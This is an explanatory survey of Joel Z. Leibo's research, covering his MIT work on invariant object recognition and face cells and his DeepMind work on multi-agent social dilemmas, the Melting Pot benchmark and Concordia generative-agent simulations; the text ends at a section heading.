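# Joel Z. Leibo: career and research from MIT neuroscience to Google DeepMind

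## Education at MIT and the move to DeepMind

Joel Z. Leibo is an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, where his title is senior staff research scientist, and he also has a visiting professorship at King's College London. He studies how groups whose members want different things cooperate, and how groups of artificial agents might do the same. He trained as a computational neuroscientist, and his first papers were about vision. In 2017 he and his colleagues at DeepMind began publishing simulations of social dilemmas, and since 2023 his team has developed Concordia, software that uses language models to simulate people. He also writes about AI alignment and whether an AI system can count as a person. He held both posts in March 2025, when he returned to MIT to give the talk *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

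Leibo earned his doctorate at MIT with Tomaso Poggio, who works on the theory of learning and vision. He overlapped there with Demis Hassabis, a postdoctoral researcher who soon afterwards co-founded DeepMind. At a 2025 talk, Leibo dated the overlap to 2009. The talk's host also retold Leibo's story that, around 2010, he introduced Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, to Hassabis at the fifth-floor coffee machine while Hinton was visiting.

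Leibo started at DeepMind as an intern in 2010, which made him one of its first researchers, and joined full time after finishing his PhD in 2013. These dates come from his biography in *Multiagent Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's notice of a seminar he gave in Berlin. MIT's library dates his thesis, *The invariance hypothesis and the ventral stream*, to 2014. He may have finished in one year and graduated in the next, as students often do.

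### The invariance hypothesis

The ventral stream is the chain of brain areas that recognises objects in images from the eyes, taking about a tenth of a second. This is harder than it seems, because two photographs of one person, from the front and from the side, can differ more, pixel by pixel, than two photographs of different people from the front. People have to recognise a stranger's face from one angle even after seeing it only once from another.

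Leibo proposed in the thesis that many properties of the ventral stream follow from three things: the problem it solves, the limits of neural hardware, and the visual world it works in. The problem gets most of the weight. A sharper version of the claim appears in the paper by Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2015), *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex*. There the invariance hypothesis is that the ventral stream computes a description of each object, its "signature", that stays the same when the image shifts, changes size or rotates. If I is an image, g is such a change and μ is the signature, then

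|μ(gI) − μ(I)| ≤ ε

for some small number ε. The signature must also differ from one object to the next, or a blank would do. Part of the appeal is economy: Anselmi and Poggio (2014), in *Representation Learning in Sensory Cortex*, justify the wider theory with a theorem that invariant descriptions allow learning from very few labelled examples.

How could neurons compute such a thing? The 2015 paper borrows an old idea about the first visual area of the cortex, where "simple" cells each detect a pattern in one position and "complex" cells combine the outputs of several simple cells. In the model, each simple cell holds one stored view of a familiar object, the template, and its response measures how closely the incoming image resembles that view. The complex cell then keeps only the largest response. Combining responses in this way goes by the name of pooling. For template number k, with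 its set of stored views Tₖ, the output is

μₖ(I) = max ⟨I, t⟩ / (‖I‖ ‖t‖), where t runs over all the views in Tₖ.

The angle brackets mean multiplying two images pixel by pixel and adding up the products, and the double bars mean the length of an image treated as a list of numbers.

Consider a toy image of four pixels in a ring, where whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. If the template is (4, 3, 0, 0), its stored views are (4, 3, 0, 0), (0, 4, 3, 0), (0, 0, 4, 3) and (3, 0, 0, 4), one for each position. Every vector in this example has length 5, so each similarity is the sum of products divided by 25. A new object, (3, 4, 0, 0), has similarities of 0.96, 0.64, 0 and 0.36 to the four views. When the object moves one pixel to the right, to (0, 3, 4, 0), the similarities become 0.36, 0.96, 0.64 and 0. Their order changes, but the largest is still 0.96. For a different object,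 (5, 0, 0, 0), the largest is 0.8 at every position. One number can't separate many objects, so the model uses many templates and takes the whole list of maxima as the signature.

The new object did not have to move for this to work, because the system had already stored views of the template as it moved. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a brain could acquire such views by linking images that occur close together in time. Successive moments of visual experience nearly always show the same object, so a cell that links them will link views of one object.

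### Why the brain has a face area

The toy example works because a shift does the same thing to every image. Shifting the object to the right has the same effect on the similarities as shifting the template to the left, whatever the two look like. Changes of size and rotations within the picture plane also behave this way. But when a head turns, the change in the image depends on the head's three-dimensional shape, which a single picture doesn't contain. Experience with turning heads can help with a new head, since heads have roughly the same shape, but it should not help with a chair.

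Leibo and colleagues used this difference to explain why certain patches of the ventral stream, the best known being the fusiform face area, respond mainly to one kind of object. Some researchers attribute these patches to expertise, because people get so much practice with faces. Others point to the layout of the visual cortex, which represents the centre and the edge of the visual field in different places. People look straight at faces, while buildings fill the edges. Leibo and colleagues argued that the patches exist because templates are only useful for objects that transform alike. Pooling over views of the wrong kind of object makes recognition worse, so the best design processes each kind separately. The layout explanation has particular difficulty accounting for the face patches in monkeys, which connect to one another in a sequence of processing stages.

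The team tested both halves of the argument in simulation. They tested shifts with 100 faces and 100 patterns of random grey noise, moving each up to 40 pixels to either side of centre. In each run the model stored 30 objects as templates and then had to match 30 others to a single reference view. It could recognise faces using noise templates, and noise using face templates, with no loss of accuracy as the shifts grew. They tested turning in depth with 40 computer-generated heads and two families of 20 invented objects, one of bumpy cones and one of pyramids between walls, at angles up to 95 degrees either way. In this test the model beat a plain pixel comparison only when the templates and test objects came from the same family.

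To measure which objects belong together, the team then filmed pairs of objects turning through the same angles, subtracted each frame from the next to record what changed, and computed how well the two records matched. The average over all pairs in a class is its transformation compatibility. Faces scored 0.576. The cones and pyramids, which the team had designed to share a shape, scored 0.953 and 0.838. Chairs scored 0.005, a standard collection of 100 household objects scored 0.006, and the bent-wire shapes that psychologists had long used in experiments on viewpoint scored almost zero. The wire-shape score fits an older finding that people are very poor at recognising new wire shapes from a new angle.

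In the final simulation, a simple procedure added objects one at a time to the most compatible group, or started a new group if none was close enough. Even when only 16 of the 156 objects were faces, all the faces ended up together. Bodies also formed large groups, but 64% of the animals and 44% of the chairs ended up alone. The face group then did better than the full set of templates at telling whether two pictures showed the same person, whereas any group worked for telling cars from airplanes. Leibo and colleagues also concluded that the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects in general, may be a patchwork of specialised areas too small for a brain scanner to resolve.

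The simulations are good evidence that the argument is coherent, but weaker evidence about brains. A procedure that sorts by compatibility will group the faces once they have a high score, so the result depends mostly on the scores. Some of the gap between 0.576 and 0.005 could be due to the materials, since the faces came from a program that generates faces and the chairs and vehicles came from a general archive of 3D models. The team also did not estimate how often people really see each kind of object, and said that this left their conjecture about the cortex without a direct test. The closest was an experiment by Srihasam and colleagues, who trained monkeys for three years to tell 26 letters and numerals apart. The monkeys saw the symbols in their home cages from all distances and angles, and the young ones developed brain regions that responded selectively to them, but an expertise account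 also predicts this. To separate the two explanations better, Leibo's team proposed training monkeys on several unfamiliar classes of object with different compatibility scores and checking whether the high-scoring classes form tighter clusters.

### Mirror-symmetric face cells

A second prediction concerns single cells. The neuroscientists Winrich Freiwald and Doris Tsao had recorded from cells in the monkey's face patches and found a progression. Cells in an early patch, ML, respond to a head at a particular angle. Cells in the last patch, AM, respond to a particular person at nearly any angle. In AL, the patch between them, a cell that responds to the left profile also responds to the right profile, but not to the face from the front. Models that pool over stored views account for ML and AM but give no reason to expect anything like AL.

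Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning*, with Freiwald now among the authors, found the reason in how the cells learn. Storing a set of separate snapshots was never a plausible thing for a neuron to do. They replaced it with a Hebbian rule, in which a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends are active together. The version they chose, Oja's rule, changes a cell's connection weights w by

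Δw = α(xy − y²w),

where x is the input, y the cell's response and α the speed of learning. The first term strengthens active connections and the second keeps them from growing without limit. Under this rule the weights of a cell settle on the first principal component of the images it has seen, the pattern along which they vary most. With some added noise or inhibition between neighbours, other cells settle on the second component, the third, and so on.

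If the images show one head turning from left profile to right, the series also contains the mirror image of each one, because faces are nearly symmetrical. Mirroring every image therefore leaves the set unchanged, so each principal component must either be symmetrical about the vertical midline or become its own negative when mirrored, with light and dark swapped. A cell tuned to a symmetrical component responds equally to both profiles. If the component is the other kind, the cell might respond with 3 to one profile and −3 to the other, but both become 9 if the next step squares the response. The result is the same for left and right profiles, although it still differs between profile and front views. Summing the squares over all the components gives a signature that barely changes as the head turns, like the responses in AM. This version did as well as stored snapshots on a test with pairs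 of face photographs, provided it kept enough components.

Many learning rules produce the invariance at the end, but the mirror symmetry in the middle depends more on the choice of rule. It did not appear when Leibo and colleagues tried independent component analysis, another common rule, and they did not expect a generic rule to produce it. The result was interesting because a property of cells deep in the brain seemed to reveal how they learn. A version came out in *Current Biology* in 2017, according to *Joel Leibo*, a publication list from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines.

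The inference looks less secure now. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) found the same tuning in ordinary image-recognition networks, which learn by correcting their errors on labelled pictures rather than by a Hebbian rule. In one such network, AlexNet, an index of mirror-symmetric tuning for faces, chairs and airplanes was below 0.1 in the earlier layers and jumped above 0.6 at the first layer that combines information from the whole image. The jump depended on training, but training on symmetrical objects of any kind was enough, even without faces. Freiwald co-wrote this paper too. Experiments could distinguish the two explanations, because Leibo's derivation starts from a turning head, while Farzmahdi and colleagues predict mirror-symmetric cells for other symmetrical objects in parts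 of the monkey brain that are not involved in processing faces.

In March 2025, the host of Leibo's talk said that both of his questions, why face areas exist and why AL cells are mirror-symmetric, were still open and that experiments had yet to test the proposed answers.

### From vision to learning agents

By the time of the talk, Leibo had been away from neuroscience for years. He claimed only "some kind of aesthetic level connection" between his work on face cells and his later work on cooperation. He said that his habits of thinking about research formed at MIT, but left the details as an exercise for the listener.

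Leibo's work at DeepMind began with single agents and reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. The online bibliography *Joel Z. Leibo* lists him as an author on several projects of this kind from 2016 and 2017. Episodic control lets an agent look up what worked in similar situations and do it again. Auxiliary tasks are extra exercises, such as predicting the next reward, that help an agent learn when rewards are rare. DeepMind Lab is a three-dimensional, first-person game world for training and testing agents. A paper with Hinton used "fast weights", connections that change quickly and then fade, to give neural networks a short-term memory. These were all team projects, some of them large, and none studied cooperation.

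In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn or act in the same environment and affect one another's rewards. When an agent is among other learners, its best action depends on what they do, and their behavior keeps changing, unlike the fixed walls of a maze that a lone agent might navigate.

The standard term for where such a process might settle is an equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which no participant can gain by changing alone. Leibo explained it in 2025 with small games. Two players each pick A, B or C, and both get a reward if they match and nothing if they don't. There are three equilibria, one for each letter, and it makes no difference which one they reach. In a second version, matching on C gives each player 3 and matching on A gives each only 1. Two players who both choose A would be better off at C, but whoever switches first gets nothing, so they stay. In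 a third version, one player does better at A and the other at B, so they disagree about where to settle.

Game theory identifies a game's equilibria, but Leibo said in a talk that it cannot predict which one will occur, and described himself as "not the biggest game theory fan". He studied the same question in his multi-agent work, but replaced the payoff tables with a pixel world where cooperating or failing to cooperate takes a long series of small movements.

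## Social dilemmas and the Melting Pot test suite

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced two of these pixel worlds. They started from the payoff table of an ordinary two-player dilemma, which needs only four numbers. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The table describes a social dilemma if

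R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S (or both).

The first two conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection and better than being exploited. The third ensures that players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The last gives them a reason to defect, which is greed if T > R and fear if P > S. The Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4) meets the first three conditions, since 3 > 1, 3 > 0 and 6 > 4, and has both motives, since 4 > 3 and 1 > 0. In Chicken (R = 3, P = 0, S = 1, T = 4) the only motive is greed, and in the Stag Hunt (R = 4, P = 1, S = 0, T = 3) it is fear.

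In such a table, a player cooperates by making a single choice, whereas in real life people have to learn to cooperate, can do so to varying degrees, and adjust as they see what others are starting to do. A sequential social dilemma is a game that similarly unfolds over time, and in which the average rewards from cooperative and defecting strategies still satisfy the inequalities.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

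In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, and a picked apple grows back after a set time. Each player can fire a beam, and two hits take the rival out of the game for a while. Hits earn no reward, but the shooter has all the apples while the rival is out. The team counted frequent use of the beam as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward. The reward is larger if both wolves are within that distance, so cooperating means hunting together.

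Each agent had its own small neural network, a deep Q-network, which took in the pixels around the agent and estimated the future reward from each of eight actions. Suppose action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′. Learning then changes the estimate Q by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where η is the speed of learning, the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′, and γ, normally 0.99, sets how much the future counts. The agents began by acting at random and ended up taking the action with the highest estimate about nine times in ten. Neither treated the other as a learner. Each adapted to the other as it would to any changing part of its surroundings.

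After 40 million steps of training, agents in worlds with few apples used the beam often, while agents in worlds with many apples mostly left each other alone. Aggression also rose when a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack, the team varied the bonus for a joint capture and the distance within which a wolf counted as present. The wolves hunted together more when either was raised. Sometimes they met before hunting, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

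To check that these were dilemmas, the team treated the peaceful agents as cooperators and the aggressive ones as defectors, played them against one another, and used the average rewards as the payoffs R, P, S and T. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunt games.

Gathering and Wolfpack can have the same kind of payoff table, but when Leibo and his colleagues gave the agents larger networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The team attributed this to what is hard to learn in each game. In Gathering, agents can pick apples while paying little attention to the other player, but hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn. Because a payoff table can't show this difference, the result is a better argument for the new method than the finding that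 scarcity leads to conflict, which few people would have doubted. But the team compared only two network sizes, and the result doesn't settle whether more capable agents generally cooperate more. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games.

Two of the co-authors, Thore Graepel and Marc Lanctot, had worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Graepel also helped devise TrueSkill, a system for rating game players, and continued to work on Leibo's social dilemma research through the first version of Melting Pot. Lanctot later led OpenSpiel, a collection of games for research. Leibo, Graepel and Lanctot all worked on value-decomposition networks, which split a team's expected reward into a sum of one part per agent.

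### Envy and guilt

Edward Hughes, another DeepMind researcher, led the next step. Hughes also worked with Leibo, Lanctot and Graepel on agents that negotiate to form teams. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, wanted groups of five to cooperate, and borrowed a model from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which people dislike unequal outcomes. In the adapted version, agent i learns from the modified reward

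uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is the reward from the game, N is the number of players, and the sums run over all the other players j. Each e is a running total of a player's rewards in which older rewards gradually fade. The model needs these totals because two players rarely pick an apple at the same instant. The α term penalises an agent for falling behind and the β term for getting ahead, and the team called them simple models of envy and guilt.

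Suppose an agent's running total is 2 and the four other players have 6, 2, 2 and 0. One player is ahead of the agent by 4 and one is behind by 2. Dividing each gap by the number of other players gives 1 and 0.5. At the values that worked best, α = 5 and β = 0.05, envy lowers the agent's reward by 5 and guilt lowers it by 0.025.

The team tested the two penalties in two games. In Cleanup, somebody has to leave the apple field to clear waste from the river that waters it, and no apples grow once waste covers 40% of the river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that the players have stripped bare. Players in both games could fine one another. The player imposing the fine lost 1 point and the target lost 50.

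Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem. In groups of five guilty agents, two kept cleaning. Envy didn't help there, because fines don't directly make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent out of five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined agents that took too many. However, the group lost a huge share of its reward to these fines.

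Hughes and colleagues argued that the penalties work as an early warning. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its harm much later, and a learning agent has trouble connecting the two. Envy and guilt come at the time of the offence. When the team delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared, which supports the argument. They also admitted that guilty agents are easy to exploit. Guilt worked in groups where every agent had it, but a selfish newcomer could have taken advantage of the others.

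### Melting Pot

The same worry applies to any agents that train together. They adapt to one another, so their results together may be a poor guide to how they would do with strangers. Testing for this used to be laborious, because building a new test environment for a single agent takes about as much work as making a new computer game. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) reduced this work in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Other players are part of an agent's environment, so designers can make a new test by keeping the game and changing the players. The team included Alexander Vezhnevets, who was later first author on the paper that introduced Concordia.

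A researcher first picks a substrate, which is the game world and its rules without the players, and trains agents in it by any method. These agents are the focal population. Melting Pot then places some of them in the same world with a background population, pre-trained agents that they have never met. The substrate and the background population together make up a scenario, and the focal agents may not train on it. The raw result is the average reward of the focal players alone, which the designers convert to a score:

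score = (focal average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average).

An agent that acts at random usually has the lowest average, and an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test scenario, usually has the highest.

One scenario uses Clean Up, a seven-player relative of the 2018 game. Six focal players join one background bot that cleans the river whenever at least two others are cleaning. If all six stay in the orchard, the bot doesn't clean either, the river fills with pollution and the apples stop growing, so at least two focal players have to do some cleaning. Apples grow best with two cleaners at a time, so the group does best when one focal player keeps cleaning alongside the bot. The score counts only the focal players' apples. If they average 100 apples each, random agents average 20 and the exploiter averages 180, the score is (100 − 20)/(180 − 20) = 0.5.

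In another Clean Up scenario, three focal players visit four bots that clean no matter what. The focal players should eat, because more cleaning would waste their time. Agents that always clean or never clean will therefore do poorly in one of the two scenarios.

The designers made such bots by rewarding them for particular events in the game and then chaining the learned behaviours with short scripts. They ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected those that failed to do their job. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version, which had more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

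In the 2021 experiments, the team trained three learning algorithms for a billion steps per agent. Each had a selfish version and, except in purely competitive games, a "prosocial" version whose agents shared their rewards. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In the Stag Hunt, for example, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but scored close to random in the tests, because they had trained only with cooperators and hadn't learned to respond to defectors. In Clean Up, though, only prosocial agents learned to do much better than random. No agent learned the cooking games. The 2022 results followed the same broad pattern, but the simplest algorithm moved from last place to first, probably because the team had added a component that rescales rewards.

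A score also depends heavily on which bots are in the background population. In several scenarios the bots were so difficult that even the exploiter did no better than a random agent, which inflated the other agents' scores. In one cooking scenario the random agent beat everyone because it stayed out of the way of competent bots. In Coins, a game where players can take each other's coins, random play scored so badly that every trained agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. Agapiou and colleagues reported all of these problems themselves. Even a sound score measures only how agents deal with the unfamiliar bots that the designers chose to build.

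### The 2023 contest and its reanalysis

Outside researchers tested the suite in 2023, when more than 600 people took part in a contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), which Leibo co-wrote, reported the results. Leibo, Hughes and Graepel had earlier written *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) with Allan Dafoe and others, setting out an agenda for building AI systems that help people and machines improve their joint welfare. The contest organisers cited it for a warning that cooperative skills can also be used for coercion, since the ability to make credible promises also lets an agent make credible threats.

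Entrants prepared agents for four substrates: Clean Up, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a berry-planting game and a fight over territory. They could practise on 22 public scenarios, but the final ranking used 51 hidden ones. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best of DeepMind's published algorithms.

The winning team wrote rules by hand for each game and trained no agents. In Clean Up, its agents walked to the west wall and lined up. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners while the others went to pick apples. In the territory game, its agents opened with a fixed sequence of moves and treated any neighbour that didn't perform it as an outsider. Other leading teams used reinforcement learning, some with extra rewards for useful behaviour. One team combined value decomposition with hand-written strategies, and discovered on the last day that it had mixed up red and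 blue in the berry game.

Trivedi and colleagues had defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to reach one's goals in ways that also promote the welfare of the group. But the ranking counted only the focal players' rewards, and teams with high scores often left the background players badly off. In one recorded game, two focal agents eliminate the only background agent and then share the territory. Melting Pot's designers had suggested in 2021 that researchers also track the background players' rewards, which would have exposed the problem. The organisers said they had expected learning agents and had not planned for hand-written rules that exploit the difference between the two groups. They also found that the top two teams owed their places to a few substrates and did very poorly in others.

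In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), including Leibo, reanalyzed the contest data to see whether the high scorers were good at cooperating. They used labels for what each scenario demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and kept seven. For each entry, they estimated the probability θ that it had each ability, and a single base rate ρ for its success when a demand is absent. The predicted score is the product of seven factors, θ for each demand present and ρ for each one absent. If ρ is 0.9 and a scenario makes two demands, for which the entry's abilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the predicted score is 0.9⁵ × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.24.

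High-scoring entries stood out mainly for their base rates, meaning they did well in scenarios that required little cooperation. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. Entries hardly differed in teaching or forgiveness, but few scenarios tested some of the abilities, so there may have been too little data to show a difference. The model also did not account for the substrate, so a high base rate could partly reflect mastery of one game. Even so, its results match the organisers' observation from the recordings that winning took general competence and good knowledge of the games, and much less cooperation than they had hoped for. The successor contest switched to language-model agents.

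### Rebuilding the games

Melting Pot is also slow. Its games run on ordinary processors, and training at full scale can take more than 1,000 of them. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included Leibo and was based mainly at King's College London, rebuilt nine social-dilemma games, most of them from Melting Pot, to run on graphics chips. Its agents see a grid of numbers instead of pixels. A single copy of the new Clean Up runs at about 1,100 steps a second, slower than the original's 2,700, but one chip can run 4,096 copies at once and reach 610,000 steps a second. A billion training steps in Coins took about 3 hours, compared with 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, depending on the training software.

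The group then checked that the rebuilt games were still dilemmas by measuring how much reward one agent gets from cooperating or defecting as the number of other cooperators changes. In Clean Up, the motive for defecting is greed. Apples need at least three cleaners, and once there are enough cleaners, an agent gets more reward by staying in the orchard. In the open version of Harvest, the motive is fear, since a single defector can take the last apple in a patch and ruin the patch for everyone.

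With faster games, researchers can train the same agents many times under different rules. Guo and colleagues used this to study how much of their rewards agents must share before they cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues, including Leibo, had studied the same question in three of the original games in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025). In their version of Harvest, groups of up to four selfish agents kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. Whoever picks an apple gets all of it, while slower regrowth hurts everyone, so each agent's share of the damage shrinks as the group grows.

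In the rebuilt Clean Up, agents that kept all their own reward earned nothing. With complete sharing the average return was 970, but it rose to 1,780 when another player's reward counted half as much to an agent as its own. A likely reason is that complete sharing makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped. By contrast, in a game about giving tokens to others, the return was 505 with complete sharing and fell to 342 when agents favoured their own reward even slightly. These returns come from agents playing with the partners they trained with. *CoDreamer* (2024) also used Melting Pot games without the test scenarios, and replaced the individual rewards with a single group reward, which removes the dilemma.

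## Concordia and the theory of appropriateness

When language models became easy to work with, simulated agents could talk to one another. Leibo's team had to choose between staying with multi-agent reinforcement learning, the method that had made it well known, and studying cooperation with a new method. Leibo said in the 2025 talk that the team chose cooperation. He saw the new work as another way to make game theory's dilemmas more lifelike. The pixel worlds had added space and time to the payoff table, and the new simulations would add language.

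Alexander (Sasha) Vezhnevets, who had worked with Leibo on both versions of Melting Pot, led the first project of this kind. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced Concordia in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. Agent-based models have existed for decades, and usually consist of many simple agents that follow fixed rules while the researcher watches what the group does. Concordia instead uses generative agents, which are simulated people whose words and actions come from a language model.

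### One step of a simulation

A Concordia agent has a long-term memory, which is a growing list of sentences about what it has experienced. The list soon gets too long to give to the language model whole, so the agent also has components, each covering one aspect of its circumstances, such as its plans or its money. A component searches the memory, has the language model summarise what it finds, and keeps the answer as a short text. Some components run ordinary code instead. A hunger component, for instance, can count calories. The agent joins the component texts into a prompt that ends by asking what the character does next. In symbols,

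a ~ p(· | f(z)),

where z is the set of component texts, f arranges them into a prompt, p is the language model, and the sign ~ means that the action a is a random draw from the model's likely continuations.

The action is only an attempt, written in plain English. A separate program, the game master, decides what comes of it. The name comes from Dungeons & Dragons, where a game master narrates the world in which the others play. Concordia's game master is built like an agent, but its components describe the state of the world. It draws an event e from

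e ~ p(· | f′(z′), a),

where z′ is its own set of component texts and f′ arranges them. It then stores the event in its memory and sends a description to any character who would have noticed. It also keeps track of quantities that the researcher wants to pin down, such as money, and can refuse a payment that a character can't afford. When a listener at MIT asked whether anything besides the language model's text represented the world, Leibo said that researchers can write as much of it in code as they like and leave the rest to the model.

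Leibo's example in the talk was a murder mystery on a train. Charlie has killed Victoria and is trying to get away with it while other passengers investigate. When Charlie says he will go to the lounge car for a drink, Leibo opened the record of this event to show the prompt behind it. The prompt included Charlie's justification for the murder, which was that Victoria was a corrupt politician and he did it for the country. The justification had its own record, a long chain of reasoning that started with Charlie's election as class president at age 12.

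Donald later tried to interview Charlie, but Charlie was drunk. Concordia allows for this because it stores the drink as a sentence in memory, which later prompts can include. In Gathering, an action had only the effects that the designers had programmed, but in Concordia the language model can supply the common knowledge that drinking makes people drunk. A researcher can follow the records from the interview back to the drink and on to the class election, although they show only which sentences went into each prompt, not why the model continued as it did.

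### The Concordia contest

The successor to the Melting Pot contest took place at NeurIPS in 2024, with 197 participants and 25 teams submitting agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), including Vezhnevets and Leibo, reported the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the code around it. That code determined what an agent kept in memory and which questions it sent the model before acting.

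There were five substrates:

| Substrate | The dilemma |
|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends want to meet but prefer different pubs, and a pub may close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over prices, and both gain if they reach a deal |
| Labor Collective Action | Enough strikers win higher wages for everyone, but each worker can earn a wage by staying at work |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and then have to keep to it |
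| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma |

As in Melting Pot, the organisers combined each substrate with background players. Copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group in "resident" scenarios, while in "visitor" scenarios the agent was in the minority and had to fit in. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains it could share with others. The ranking in the 2023 contest had not ensured this.

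The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills it should require. Requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion. The logs also showed agents getting distracted from their task, making selfish decisions, and departing from the strategy in their own code.

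Smith and colleagues blamed many of these failures on the language model. They had picked Gemma 2 partly for its price, and much stronger models have come out since, so the scores are a poor guide to what such agents can do now. Several participants also reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios than in the 14 hidden ones. These participants may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice set.

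### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

The contest was about artificial agents, but Concordia's makers also want to learn about human societies, and for that the simulated people have to resemble real ones. Vezhnevets and colleagues themselves raised several doubts about this. A language model may reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of its members' real experience, and this may be worse for minorities. Its training data also includes many papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma, which surely affects how it plays. It will simulate some people better than others, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can change its answers.

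Their main reply was that researchers should check their simulations, ideally against new data on how people behave in the situation being modelled, which could not have influenced the model. A good match on one research question doesn't carry over to the next. Where such data are impossible to get, researchers can check for agreement with established theory, though this is weaker evidence. The team also thought that a simulation used to choose the next experiment needs less support than one used to set policy. They saw a possible advantage in simulating people who distrust others, because such people don't answer pollsters' calls but millions of them are online, where language models get much of their training text. In 2023 all this was a plan. The team said the field's highest priority was to find out when results carry over to real life, and they left that question open.

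In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) added one-sentence rules of behaviour to the profiles of language-model agents and compared each run with an identical run without the rule. Across four simulated worlds, 12 of 23 rules clearly moved the group's behaviour in the predicted direction. But wording turned out to be a serious problem. Different phrasings of inequity aversion could move behaviour in opposite directions, and changing a sentence's position in the profile could change its effect. Hughes and Leibo had given inequity aversion to their learning agents as a formula, so its meaning was unambiguous.

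A simulation can make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. In a simulated world meant to show cooperation spreading from person to person, contributions sometimes changed in the first round, before anyone had seen what a partner did. Liu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to screen explanations before testing them on people. Vezhnevets and colleagues had said something similar.

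### People as pattern completers

In December 2024 Leibo and 13 co-authors, with Vezhnevets second, published a long paper with the same title as the later MIT talk. It sets out a theory of how people know what is appropriate, and it starts from five facts:

- What is appropriate depends on the situation, on people's roles and on their culture.
- It is arbitrary, in that a community could have settled on something else. People may still care about it enormously. One group of religious dissenters accepted persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three.
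- Acting appropriately is usually automatic. Two colleagues hurrying across a campus can chat, dodge students and steer clear of the junior one's pending promotion, all without much thought.
- Standards can last for decades and then change quickly.
- People back them with sanctions, the approval and disapproval that encourage or discourage behaviour.

To explain these facts, Leibo models a person as a Concordia agent. He considers this a useful way to describe what people do, not a claim that the brain is a language model. Suppose Alice's memory and senses supply three sentences: she is hungry, she likes apples, and there is an apple and a banana in front of her. A language model asked what Alice does next will probably answer that she eats the apple. Leibo calls this predictive pattern completion. If Alice also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably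 eat the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden would have the same effect here, but she would also recall it on many other occasions.

The questions in the prompt can vary. Leibo's favourite set, which comes from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, is about what kind of situation the agent is in, what kind of person it is, and how someone like that would normally behave there. With another set, the agent lists its options, works out their consequences and picks the one with the highest expected value. A researcher can put both kinds of agent in the same simulation and compare them.

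The model has no numerical reward, unlike the agents that played Gathering and Cleanup. Leibo objects to rewards because the researcher has to decide in advance what agents want, which makes it awkward to explain how tastes form. In his model, someone who remembers many happy hours of classical music can conclude that they are the kind of person who likes it.

### How sanctions create norms

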